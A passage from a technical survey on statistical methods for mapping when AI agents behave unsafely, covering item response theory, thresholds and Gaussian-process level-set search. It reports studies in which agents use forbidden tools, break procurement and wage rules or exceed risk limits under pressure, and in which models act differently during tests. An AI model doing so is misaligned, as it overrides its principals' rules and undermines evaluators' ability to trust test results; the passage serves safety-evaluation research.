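The second factor is largest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. Squaring a favors items that separate models sharply. Suppose the current estimate is θ = 0. An item with a = 1 and b = 0 has information of 0.25. A second item, with a = 2 and b = 1, has 0.42, even though the model would pass it only 12% of the time. A third, with a = 2 and b = 3, has only 0.01 because the model would almost certainly fail it. The tester therefore gives the second item, updates θ, recalculates the information of the remaining items and chooses the next one the same way.

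In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this to eight benchmarks and 192 chat models. They calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and evaluated the shortened tests on the rest. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items, at 97–99% less cost than the full benchmark. The advantage faded as the tests grew longer, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

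In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found similarly uneven reductions in test length. They measured how well a shortened test reproduced the full test's safety ranking of models. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items (99.9% fewer) were enough for a correlation of 0.91. Wherever the adaptive method reached a correlation of 0.90, it used at least 80% fewer items than the full test. But on HarmBench, randomly selected items did as well as adaptively selected ones, and on SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 after about 556 items, while the adaptive method still hadn't reached it after 3,000.

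Both studies scored chat models on single prompts, and Spagliardi and colleagues leave agents to future work. The savings also exclude calibration, which requires up to a million responses (192 models on the 5,255 original items) and is worthwhile only if testers reuse the benchmark many times. Someone studying one agent in one new scenario has no such set of past results.

Estimates of sharpness can be too high even with large calibration sets. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their set of models in half and picked the 25 items with the steepest curves in one half. In the other half, those items were only 28% as steep on AdvBench and 38% as steep on HarmBench. Adding a mild assumption against extreme slopes raised these figures to 68% and 76%. The same kind of assumption would help when fitting a dose-response curve to few runs.

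The selection rule itself does carry over to agents. It is an acquisition rule, a formula that uses the model fitted so far to pick the next setting to test. For the purchasing agent, a run at x = 6 gives almost three times as much information about the position of the curve as a run at the 10% threshold. But this holds only if the tester knows the slope. If the true slope were 0.6 and the tester assumed 0.8, extrapolating down from the midpoint would put the threshold at 3.25 instead of 2.3, and every target in between would wrongly count as safe. Some runs therefore have to test the low end. With several parameters, the curve becomes a surface, and choosing the next run gets harder.

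### When there is no single threshold

Every method so far assumes that the unsafe rate rises steadily and crosses the tolerance once. A bargaining experiment shows how often language models can break that assumption. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 small open-weight models on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing. In a second version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who wants the most points should reject offers below 40.

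At first the models also made the offers, and most never proposed a split between 30 and 40, where following the incentive and repeating familiar human behavior lead to different choices. Bin Tareaf then presented nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, in 20 games each, with and without the payment for rejecting. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained for reasoning, put its threshold at the level the payment implied. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Two models moved their thresholds too little, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Qwen3-32B had no threshold without the payment and one at 30 with it, close to the level at which people usually start rejecting.

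Three models had no threshold even when rejecting offers could earn them more points. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40. A single overall rejection rate would have hidden these differences, since a model that rejects nearly everything can look as if it is responding to the incentive. The decisions weren't harmful and the models used no tools, so the proportions may not carry over to agents in safety tests. The design still applies to those tests, because it fixes the settings in advance and checks whether the threshold moves when the incentive changes.

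The assumption also fails if the unsafe rate rises and then falls. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* tested 12 models as procurement chatbots. A regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. The prompt mentioned either no fine, a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, a $4,800 fine with a "possible" audit or a $7,200 fine with a "likely" one. The researchers ran each combination of fine level and rule wording 25 times.

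With the rule worded as a command, Gemini 3 Flash complied in every trial when there was no fine. Compliance dropped to 34% with the smallest fine and returned to 100% with the largest. Its unsafe region is therefore between the two ends of the scale, with an edge on each side, and a tester who checked only the ends would conclude that it always complied. Five of the other models complied every time with the smallest fine. The study's explanation, suggested earlier for Kimi K2.5, is that a fine looks like a price. This fits Gemini's full compliance without a fine, when a buyer that cared only about cost would have chosen the cheapest supplier. But the stated likelihood of an audit rises with the fine, so the results can't show what the amount alone does.

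The direction of an effect can also reverse between versions of a task. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) varied the share of agents in groups of ten language-model agents that received instructions meant to make them behave well. Raising that share lowered an index of harmful group behavior by 1.8 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.8 in Japanese. These results don't show whether either language has a threshold, but a curve fitted to the combined data would describe neither language. In a follow-up with 16 languages, eight showed the expected improvement and the other eight showed no effect or the opposite effect.

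### How sharp are the measured transitions?

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* reports the most abrupt change in an agent test. Its agents worked through 30 periods, keeping their memory throughout, and their performance target became harder after periods 10 and 20. In a portfolio test, they had to reach a return without exceeding a limit on risky holdings. All eight models complied fully in the first phase. In the second, compliance suddenly collapsed in seven of them, as mentioned earlier, while Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the limit in only 20% of decisions. A control group whose target stayed the same never broke the limit.

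In the wage test, the target fell below the legal minimum only in the last phase. Three models still paid the legal wage every time, and the other five broke the law in 47% to 100% of decisions.

The study attributes the step-like pattern to the schedule. The target changed only twice, so the agents faced just three levels of pressure. The violation rate might rise gradually between the first and second portfolio targets, but no run tested a target in between. A lawful trade could also meet the first target but not the second, so some of the jump may reflect the point at which breaking the rule became useful. The rate didn't always keep rising, since Qwen3-Max went from 100% in the second portfolio phase to 60% in the third, under an even harder target. Each figure is based on about 30 decisions from three simulations, and those decisions weren't independent because the agents remembered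 earlier periods.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) used a much finer scale. Each agent had a safe tool and a forbidden tool for the same job, and the safe tool always returned an error. The first round applied no pressure. Up to 12 more rounds followed, each opening with a more forceful message about, for example, a deadline or a shortage of money. The run ended as soon as the agent used the forbidden tool. Averaged across 12 models, the share of runs in which the agent used the forbidden tool was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% by the end.

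The curves differ greatly between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's curve neared its maximum by the fourth pressure level, while GPT-4o's rose almost in a straight line. Sehwag and colleagues read this as a difference in resilience. However, the curves are cumulative, counting every run that has failed so far, so they can never fall. They would rise even if the pressure had no effect, because each round gives the agent another chance to use the forbidden tool.

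The last column of the table shows how much this matters for five models. If an agent's chance of failing were independent in each of the 13 rounds and equal to p₀, its chance in the round without pressure, the share failing by the end would be 1 − (1 − p₀)¹³, which is the figure in that column.

| Model | Harmful without pressure | Harmful by the highest level | Average level at failure | Expected from 13 equal chances |
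|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 2.5 | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 1.8 | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 5.8 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 2.3 | 38.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 1.1 | 99.8% |

GPT-4o's result is almost exactly what repeated chances alone would produce. More than 90% of its harmful calls came immediately after a new pressure message, so the messages probably prompted it to act, but there is little sign that stronger messages worked better than weak ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed twice as often as repetition can explain, so either the pressure or the constant errors from the safe tool must have raised its failure rate. The other three models failed less often than calculated, but this doesn't rule out an effect of pressure, because scenarios differ and an agent that has refused once in a given scenario will probably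 refuse again. Running the same scenarios with neutral reminders instead of pressure messages would separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition.

Whether these models have a threshold at all depends on the tolerance chosen. At a tolerance of 10%, six of the 12 models exceeded it without any pressure, so their thresholds lie below the bottom of the scale. At 20%, o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 never reached it.

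Averaging over scenarios can also turn many sharp thresholds in different places into one gradual curve. The PropensityBench averages combine 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure. Suppose the purchasing agent had a transition 0.55 points wide for each product it buys, with midpoints spread evenly between targets of 3 and 9. Averaged over all products, its unsafe rate would climb from 10% at a target of about 3.6 to 90% at about 8.4, a range nearly nine times as wide as the transition for any single product.

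The definition of the outcome can move a threshold even further. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o mini's output back to it for 30 steps, inserted a passage of text along the way, and grouped the resulting texts by similarity. The outcome was a change of group, not harm, and the model had no tools. Kaplanski reports these half-effect doses:

| What counts as an effect | Memory | Dose for a 50% effect |
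|---|---|---|
| The run ends in a different group from an otherwise identical run without the insertion | Last 12,000 characters | About 40 tokens |
| The insertion moves the run out of its original group, and it is still outside at the end | Full history | About 400 tokens |
| The insertion moves the run into a new group, and it is still in that group at the end | Full history | About 1,500 tokens |
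| Either kind of lasting change | Last 12,000 characters | Not reached by 400 tokens |

The 40-token figure is less alarming than it sounds because two runs with no insertion already ended in different groups 35% of the time, so the curve had to rise only 15 points to cross 50%. With an insertion, the rate leveled off at about 67%. A plain logistic curve runs from 0 to 100%, so it doesn't suit such data, and a tester should let the fit estimate the floor and the ceiling as well. The 1,500-token figure is imprecise, since the measured rate there was 51% with a Wilson interval of 41% to 61%. Kaplanski places the true half-effect dose between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens the measured rate fell back to 32%, so even this curve didn't rise steadily, although most of the dip disappeared when the loops ran for another 50 steps.

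### Checking for a threshold before locating it

Before starting a staircase or any other search, a tester should check whether there is a threshold to find by doing a modest number of runs across the whole range, including both ends and several settings in between. Each run should use a fresh agent, and the settings should come in random order. The hundred purchasing runs described earlier would pass this check because breaches become more common at every step. Counts like 0, 13 and 0 out of 20 would fail it, and the tester would have to look for two edges. If the agent is over the tolerance at the lowest setting, or under it at the highest, the threshold lies outside the range.

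Confirming that the low end is safe requires the most runs. It takes 35 runs without a breach to bring the upper limit of the Wilson interval below 10%. At a target of 2, where the purchasing agent's true unsafe rate is 3.9%, 35 runs in a row would be clean only about a quarter of the time, so the tester will usually need more runs or a lower starting point.

Person-fit, a further check from item response theory, flags models that fail easy items while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried it on models told to act with extra caution during a test. It caught at least 90% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, when the caution applied only to one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase, but it caught 35% when the caution applied to every item. Person-fit is good at detecting when a single curve doesn't fit, but it can easily miss a curve that has shifted as a whole.

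A grid of settings can't show that a transition is narrower than the gap between two neighboring settings, so a tester who sees a jump should add settings inside the gap. If the pressure rose in steps, those steps have to become smaller too. Separate runs at each pressure level are better than one long conversation that goes through every level, because a single conversation mixes the effect of pressure with the effect of repetition.

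Finally, the tester should fit each task separately before averaging, because averaging sharp curves with different thresholds can produce a gradual one. At 100 runs per task, however, 20 versions of the purchasing task would take 2,000 runs, and each threshold would still be uncertain by more than a percentage point either way.

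## Estimating the unsafe region with Gaussian processes

With two parameters the boundary is a curve, and with more it is a surface. To extend a dose-response curve to several parameters, the tester must assume a shape for the boundary, such as the purchasing agent's straight line. There is little reason to expect the boundaries of real agents to be straight.

When the shape of the unsafe region is unknown, the usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. It predicts the unsafe rate at untested settings from results at nearby ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The tester uses both to decide which settings to call safe and which to test next.

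### How a Gaussian process makes predictions

Let f(x) be the log-odds of harm at setting x. A Gaussian process represents the tester's uncertainty about f as a probability distribution. Under it, the values of f at any finite set of settings follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. The tester chooses a prior mean μ₀, which is a guess at the log-odds before any runs, and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the log-odds at two settings. If the covariance is high, the two settings probably have similar log-odds, so testing one also gives information about the other.

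A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = v·exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

Here v is the variance of the initial guess, and the length scale ℓ controls how far a test's influence reaches. With several parameters, each has its own length scale, and the exponents add.

Now suppose the tester has measured the log-odds at several settings. Let y be the list of measurements, K the matrix of kernel values between the tested settings, N a diagonal matrix holding the noise variance of each measurement, and k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each tested setting. The updated prediction at x has mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), given by

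m(x) = μ₀ + k(x)ᵀ(K + N)⁻¹(y − μ₀)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + N)⁻¹k(x).

The first formula starts from the guess and adds a weighted sum of the differences between the measurements and the guess. The second starts from the prior variance and subtracts the amount by which the tests reduce it.

This example uses the purchasing agent with no fine and two batches from the dose-response example: 10 breaches in 20 runs at a target of 6, and 1 in 20 at a target of 2. The measured log-odds are 0 and −2.9, with noise variances, approximately 1/(n·p̂(1 − p̂)), of 0.2 and 1.05. The prior guess for the log-odds is −2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the length scale is two percentage points.

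| Target | True log-odds | Prediction from the batch at 6 alone | Prediction from both batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.2 | m = −1.7, s = 2.0 | m = −2.7, s = 0.9 |
| 4 | −1.6 | m = −0.8, s = 1.6 | m = −1.4, s = 1.3 |
| 6 | 0 | m = −0.1, s = 0.4 | m = −0.1, s = 0.4 |

At a target of 4, where there were no runs, the prediction is close to the truth but very uncertain. The 95% interval, m ± 1.96s, covers unsafe rates from 2% to 77%.

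The accuracy of these intervals depends on the kernel. With a length scale of 8 instead of 2, the batch at 6 alone would cut the standard deviation at a target of 2 from 2.0 to 1.0, with no extra evidence. Testers normally set v and ℓ to the values that make the observed results most likely. With few runs, this can easily produce a length scale that is too long, which makes the intervals too narrow.

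### The level-set loop

In each cycle of the search, the tester fits the Gaussian process to all the runs so far and calculates an interval for the log-odds at every candidate setting. The tester labels a setting unsafe if its whole interval lies above h, the log-odds of the tolerance, and safe if the whole interval lies below h. The tester then runs the agent at the most ambiguous remaining setting and repeats the cycle.

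"Most ambiguous" needs a definition, and the best-known one is the straddle score, which Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*:

straddle(x) = 1.96·s(x) − |m(x) − h|.

The score is high where the prediction is uncertain, close to the threshold, or both. It is positive only if the 95% interval contains h. Here are three invented settings at a tolerance of 10%, where h = −2.2:

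| Setting | m | s | 95% interval | As unsafe rates | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 0.3 | −2.6 to −1.4 | 7% to 20% | 0.39 |
| B | −4.0 | 1.5 | −6.9 to −1.1 | 0.1% to 26% | 1.14 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 to 1.0 | 27% to 73% | −1.22 |

C is already classed as unsafe because its whole interval lies above −2.2. The tester runs B next. The best guess for B's unsafe rate is below 2%, but the model has so little evidence near B that the rate could be as high as 26%, whereas A is already known to be close to the boundary.

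A rule based only on the chance of a wrong classification would choose A, because there is a 25% chance that A is on the safe side and only a 12% chance that B is on the unsafe side. Bryan and colleagues found that once rules of this kind find a point near the boundary, they keep testing around it and leave the rest of the space unexplored. In a test on a wavy function of two variables, the entropy rule, which makes the same choices, hadn't reached 99% accuracy after 10,000 tests. Random testing needed 617 on average, always testing the most uncertain point needed 207, and straddle needed 106. With four variables and a target of 95% accuracy, straddle needed 1,265 tests and random testing 6,254. These savings are for functions whose values could be read directly, which is much easier than inferring an unsafe rate from runs.

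### The LSE algorithm

*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) turned the loop into a complete algorithm called LSE. One application was mapping where the algae in a lake exceed a danger level, using a mobile sensor whose battery drains with every measurement.

LSE remembers the intervals from earlier rounds. For each setting it keeps C(x), the range that all the intervals so far have in common, which can shrink but never grow. The ambiguity of a setting is the distance from h to the nearer end of that range:

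a(x) = min(max C(x) − h, h − min C(x)).

LSE next tests the unclassified setting with the highest ambiguity. This rule would be identical to the straddle rule if LSE used only the latest interval and that interval extended 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the mean.

LSE can finish because it allows a slack ε, classing a setting as unsafe if min C(x) + ε > h and as safe if max C(x) − ε ≤ h. Suppose ε = 0.3 and, after more runs, the latest interval for A is −3.0 to −2.0. The overlap with its earlier interval is −2.6 to −2.0. Subtracting 0.3 from the upper end gives −2.3, which is below h = −2.2, so LSE classes A as safe. The slack lets the tester finish sooner, but a "safe" setting may then have log-odds up to −1.9, an unsafe rate of 13%. A cautious tester could apply the slack only when classing settings as unsafe, and treat any still undecided as unsafe.

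LSE never revises a classification, so it can't correct an error caused by a bad early interval. Its convergence theorem therefore requires wider intervals than straddle uses. For a grid of 21 targets and 11 fines, with a 5% chance of any error beyond the slack, the formula gives intervals that extend 4.2 standard deviations on either side of the mean in the first round and 6.0 by the hundredth. The theorem also assumes that the tester has chosen the right kernel.

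### Harmful or acceptable: outcomes without a number

The formulas so far assume that each measurement is a number with Gaussian noise, but an agent run gives only a label. The purchasing example handled this by converting the breach rate in each batch of 20 runs to log-odds. That fails when a batch contains no breaches, because the log-odds of a zero rate are minus infinity, and safe settings usually produce such batches.

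The solution is to keep the Gaussian process for f(x) and add a link function that converts f(x) into the probability of a harmful label. The logistic link, the same curve as in the dose-response fit, keeps f in log-odds. The probit link, p = Φ(f), uses the cumulative normal distribution, so a tolerance of 10% corresponds to h = −1.28. With either link, the model can use single runs, and a clean run lowers the prediction modestly. The exact formulas for m and s no longer apply, so software approximates the distribution of f given the data with a normal distribution. One standard method, the Laplace approximation, finds the most probable values of f and estimates the uncertainty from how quickly the probability falls around them.

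Single labels are also very noisy. If the unsafe rate is p, one outcome, counted as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). At an unsafe rate of 10% this is 0.3, three times the rate, and at 1% it is about ten times the rate.

The straddle rule can fail when results are this noisy. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, tested eight search strategies on problems modeled on human perception, plus a standard mathematical test function. In the perception problems, a simulated person says which of two stimuli contains a signal, and the search maps where the answer is right 75% of the time. Straddle was among the best strategies with two parameters, but with eight parameters it did worse than quasi-random testing, which spreads tests evenly and ignores the results.

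The problem comes from the edges of the parameter space, where predictions are uncertain because a setting has neighbors on only one side. With yes/no outcomes, this uncertainty never falls far enough for the rule to shift its tests elsewhere. On the six-parameter test function, a related rule placed 99% of its tests near an edge, compared with 47% for quasi-random testing.

For each candidate setting, the strategies that did best with many parameters calculate how the whole map would change after a "yes" and after a "no", and weight the two results by their probabilities. One strategy picks the candidate expected to most reduce total uncertainty about which settings lie on which side of the threshold. Choosing a test generally took less than a second, which is negligible next to an agent run. Letham and colleagues recommend that every study include random or quasi-random testing as a baseline.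 This baseline is also useful when searching for an agent's boundary, because a sophisticated rule can do worse than spreading tests evenly.

### Repeating a run or trying a new setting

The tester can spend 20 runs on one setting or divide them among several. A Gaussian process shares information between neighbors, so dividing them loses less than one might expect. Take the earlier kernel and an unsafe rate of about 17%:

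| How the 20 runs are divided | s at target 3 | s at target 4 | s at target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at target 4 | 1.07 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| 10 at target 3, 10 at target 5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Dividing the runs gives a slightly worse estimate at 4 and much better estimates on either side. If every run takes the same resources, testing new settings is usually more useful than repeating old ones.

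Repeats make more sense when setting up a scenario takes more effort than running it, for example because someone has to check each new version by hand. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic et al., 2016) lets the search choose among measurements that differ in how noisy they are and how many resources they use. A batch of 20 runs would count as a more precise measurement than a single run, but one that uses more resources. Repeats also help show whether a surprising result is chance or a real local change. Without them, the model has to rely on the kernel to tell the two apart.

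### Categorical parameters in a kernel

Two harnesses have no numerical distance between them, but the kernel only has to define a covariance between settings. When two settings use different harnesses, the tester can multiply the kernel for the numerical parameters by a factor ρ. The model fits a separate map for each harness if ρ = 0 and the same map for all of them if ρ = 1.

Suppose ρ = 0.5, and the only data are the 20 runs at a target of 6 in the first harness. At that target, the prediction for the first harness has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The prediction for the second harness has a mean of −1.05 and a standard deviation of 1.75. The data move the second prediction about halfway from the prior guess to the first harness's mean, and most of its uncertainty remains.

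Giving each category its own 0-or-1 coordinate, as described earlier, amounts to using the same ρ for every pair of categories. This fits poorly if two harnesses are nearly identical and a third is very different. The tester can then set or estimate a separate ρ for each pair, though estimating each additional ρ takes more runs.

### Learning what a person will approve

The probit model has been proposed for agents, but for a different question. In *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, Ou (2026) considers an agent that proposes actions and a software gateway that allows each one, blocks it or asks a human supervisor. Here x describes the action and its context, and f(x) is the supervisor's tolerance for the risk. The supervisor approves with probability Φ(f(x)). After some approvals and denials, the predicted chance of approval is

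Φ(m / √(1 + s²)).

Suppose the gateway allows anything above 90% and blocks anything below 10%. With m = 1.5 and s = 0.3, the predicted chance is 92%, so the gateway allows the action. With the same m but s = 2, the predicted chance is 75%, so the gateway refers the action to a human. Uncertainty moves the prediction toward 50%, so unfamiliar actions tend to be referred.

This models which actions a supervisor would approve, not how the agent behaves, so it would look the same whether the agent proposed forbidden actions constantly or never. To map an agent's boundary with the same mathematics, a tester would replace the approvals with a judge's labels and the proposed actions with task parameters.

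Ou tested the gateway in a simulation with 18 tools, 7 task contexts and an artificial supervisor whose tolerance drifted and was abruptly reset halfway through. The kernel was the product of a similarity between actions, a similarity between contexts and a factor that gave old decisions less weight. In the main evaluation phase, the gateway handled 68% of actions without asking the supervisor, and 97.3% of those decisions were right. A version that learned about each tool separately was right 69% of the time. The kernel also generalized to writing a file to a test folder, a combination the gateway had never asked about, and the gateway was right in 98.7% of those cases.

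Choosing questions where the model was most uncertain gave 76.5% accuracy near the boundary, compared with 78.4% for the same number of random questions. The gap is small relative to the variation between simulations, but random questions also did better when the supervisor's tolerance had no sudden reset. According to Ou, once the model's uncertainty about a region is low, the search rule selects no more questions there, so any errors in that region go uncorrected. An agent tester can guard against this by reserving some runs, perhaps one in ten, for randomly chosen settings.

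### Parameters that push in one direction

Each of the remaining methods addresses a weakness of the basic loop. Their tests used mathematical functions, simulators and industrial data, and none involved an AI agent. ProEval applies Gaussian processes to generative models, but to estimate averages and find failures rather than to map boundaries.

A plain Gaussian process does not assume that a tougher target makes a breach more likely. If the tester is sure that it does, one result can show that many settings are safe. When the upper end of the interval at a 3% target lies below h, every easier target with the same fine must be safe too. Losalka and Scarlett build an algorithm on this idea in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2023). For each combination of the other parameters, it finds the highest value of the monotone parameter that is still safe according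 to the upper bound. It then tests the point with the most uncertain prediction among these.

The algorithm also tries to avoid crossing the threshold while it searches. This matters for a physical machine or an agent with real tools, but much less for an agent with simulated tools, where a harmful run does no damage. The tests used invented functions and a simulated pendulum, with noiseless measurements.

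The assumption is risky for agents. Gemini 3 Flash complied less when there was a small fine than when there was none, so a method that assumed fines always deter would have produced an incorrect map even with accurate data. The check for a single threshold described earlier should come before relying on this assumption.

### Searching without a grid

LSE classifies a fixed list of settings, and covering twelve parameters at five values each would require about 244 million of them. A coarse grid can also miss a narrow unsafe region. Bryan and colleagues avoided a grid by drawing a new set of random candidates in each round and testing the one with the highest score.

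Ngo and colleagues, whose car-design example appeared earlier, search the continuous space directly with a different score:

s(x) / max(ε, |m(x) − h|).

The small constant ε keeps the score from becoming enormous at points almost exactly on the threshold. Its size can change the order of testing. With ε = 0.1, setting A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.83, so A comes first. With ε = 0.5, A drops to 0.6 and B comes first, as it does under the straddle rule. One of their applications is fairly close to AI safety testing. It finds the conditions, such as image brightness, under which a trained machine-learning model stays above a required accuracy. But that model classifies images and doesn't take actions.

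### Settings the tester can't control exactly

The test that runs sometimes differs slightly from the one the tester intended. For example, the simulated user in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* could press the agent harder in one run than in another.

Factories face a similar problem when a cheap X-ray machine hits a point near its target and an expensive one hits the target itself. *Active learning for level set estimation under cost-dependent input uncertainty* (Inatsu, Karasuyama and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for choosing both the target and the machine. It scores each option by the expected number of newly classified points, averaged over the places where the beam might land and divided by the cost. After the measurement, it records the result at the point the beam actually hit. An agent tester could similarly have someone rate the pressure in each transcript and use that rating, rather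 than the intended level, as the parameter.

Other details are beyond the tester's control after deployment, such as how each user words a request. The tester may then want to know whether a setting is unsafe for more than, say, 5% of wordings. Lee and Song (2025), in *Nested Superlevel Set Estimation for Simulation Optimization Under Parameter Uncertainty*, solve this problem for simulations of uncertain systems. They use one Gaussian process to cover both the chosen settings and the uncertain details, and each test pairs a setting with one version of those details. They replace the full range of details with a random sample. By their error bound, if the tester knew for certain which of 200 sampled wordings were unsafe, the unsafe share of the sample would be within ten percentage points of the true share with a probability of at least 96%. Checking a limit as low as 5% would take a much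 larger sample.

### Many parameters

With dozens of parameters, almost every setting is far from every tested one. Uncertainty is therefore high nearly everywhere, so the straddle score is almost constant and the search is little better than random.

*High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Trong and colleagues, 2026) presents TRLSE, an algorithm that concentrates its search in small boxes called trust regions. Each box has its own Gaussian process, fitted only to tests in and around it. In every round, TRLSE moves the center of each box to the point where the predicted value is closest to the threshold. A box's volume grows by a factor of up to about 1.8 if the predictions inside it are centered on the threshold, and shrinks to as little as a quarter if they all lie well to one side. TRLSE discards any box that falls below half its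 starting volume and uses a straddle score over the rest of the space to place a new one. It uses a second straddle score to choose the next test inside the boxes. At the end, the local models classify the settings inside the boxes and a global model classifies everything else.

On eight problems with 10 to 1,000 parameters, TRLSE was at least as accurate as the other methods tested in most cases. On the two largest problems, plain straddle found almost none of the target region. TRLSE takes longer to compute. On one problem with 200 parameters, it took 16.5 hours, compared with 19 minutes for straddle, though that may be acceptable when the runs themselves are slow or expensive.

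Those problems returned numbers rather than yes/no labels, which made them easier than agent tests in one important way. Letham and colleagues handled yes/no labels, but only with up to eight parameters. *Propensity Inference* has 12 factors and a harmful-or-not label, so neither result covers a study like it. For now, a tester running such a study would probably do better to find the few parameters that matter and map only those.

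### When to stop

Testers often stop when the budget runs out, whether or not the map is good enough. LSE stops when it has classified every setting, which can take a very long time if some settings lie almost exactly on the boundary.

The rule in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) allows a third verdict, "too close to call", for settings within a chosen margin of the threshold. For each setting, the Gaussian process gives three probabilities: that the setting is above the threshold, that it is below, and that it is outside the margin. Call the smallest of the three r(x). The next test goes to the setting with the largest r(x), and testing stops when

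1 − Σ r(x) ≥ δ,

where the sum covers all candidate settings and δ is the required confidence, such as 95%. If the Gaussian process is right, all the verdicts are then correct together with at least that probability.

A margin of 0.3 either side of −2.2 covers unsafe rates from about 8% to 13%. With this margin, r starts at 0.25 for A, 0.12 for B and practically zero for C. The total confidence, which is one minus their sum, is 63%, so testing continues, starting with A. If further runs bring A to m = −2.1 and s = 0.1, it is still unclear which side of the threshold A is on, but A is almost certainly inside the margin, so its r falls to 0.02. Testing then moves to B. If B's standard deviation drops to 0.8 with the mean unchanged, its r falls to 0.01, the total confidence reaches about 96%, and testing stops.

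The rule gets much stricter as the list of settings grows. With 1,000 settings and δ = 95%, the average r has to fall below 0.00005. Ishibashi and colleagues tested the rule on mathematical functions and on quality data from silicon ingots, where it stopped once the map was accurate enough. For agents, the noise in single labels would make such a small average hard to reach, so a tester would need a short list of settings or a lower δ.

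### Jumps that a smooth kernel blurs

The kernels used so far assume that the unsafe rate changes gradually, but it can jump. For the overgenerous refund agent, it jumps at the $100 permission limit. Suppose a tester measures log-odds of −3 at $90 and +3 at $110, and fits a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of $20 and a prior mean of zero. The fitted curve rises smoothly between the two points and crosses the 10% tolerance at about $93, so refunds from $93 to $100 look unsafe even though the rules allow them. More tests near $100 would reduce the error, but a smooth curve can't reproduce the step exactly.

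The tester knows the permission limit from the rules, so the fix is simply to fit separate models below and above it. A jump in the agent's own behavior at an unknown point is harder to handle.

Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, learn only the boundary, rather than predicting the value at each setting. They use a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary where it leaves the widest gap between two groups of labeled points. Only the points closest to the boundary determine its position, so the size of the jump in the simulation's output doesn't matter. To choose new tests, the algorithm generates many candidates along the current boundary and picks a well-spaced subset, so that it doesn't keep testing the same stretch. In their experiments, it often needed fewer simulations than other classification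 methods, especially when the boundary was strongly curved or there were more parameters.

Betti and colleagues assume that the same setting always gives the same result, and they leave noisy simulators to future work. An agent's results can vary at the same setting, so a harmful run may appear among acceptable ones on the safe side of the boundary. A classifier trained on single runs would also tend to place the boundary where harmful and acceptable runs are equally common, at an unsafe rate of 50%. A tester with a tolerance of 10% could count every harmful run nine times, which moves the boundary to the 10% rate, but each chance harmful run would then have nine times the influence on where the boundary falls. Where the unsafe rate jumps from almost zero to almost 100%, the 10% and 50% boundaries coincide and the method should work with little change. Where the rate climbs gradually, a Gaussian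 process with a probit or logistic link is the better choice.

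## Searching for failures with Bayesian optimization and diversity methods

Someone about to release an agent may first want to know the worst it can do, and a developer trying to fix it needs a varied set of failures to study. Neither aim necessarily requires mapping the whole edge of the unsafe region. The Gaussian process from the level-set search can serve both aims with only a change to the acquisition rule, though the new rule selects very different settings to run.

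### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization searches for the input that maximizes an unknown function, using few evaluations. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes a loop like the level-set one, except that it returns a single point, the one with either the highest observed value or the highest predicted value. In a safety test, the function is the log-odds of harm, so the search returns the setting where harm is most likely, among those it can find.

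The most common acquisition rule is expected improvement. If f⁺ is the highest value found so far, it scores each candidate by how far the candidate should exceed f⁺ on average, counting any shortfall as zero:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)] = (m − f⁺)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), with z = (m − f⁺)/s.

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prediction at x, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. A tester can't observe f directly from agent runs, so they would have to use the highest predicted value as f⁺.

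The upper confidence bound is simpler:

UCB(x) = m(x) + κ·s(x).

With κ = 1.96, it is the upper end of the 95% interval. Both rules favor settings where the prediction is high or uncertain. The table applies them to the three invented settings from the straddle score example, assuming the highest log-odds so far is 0 (an unsafe rate of 50%).

| Setting | m | s | Straddle score | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
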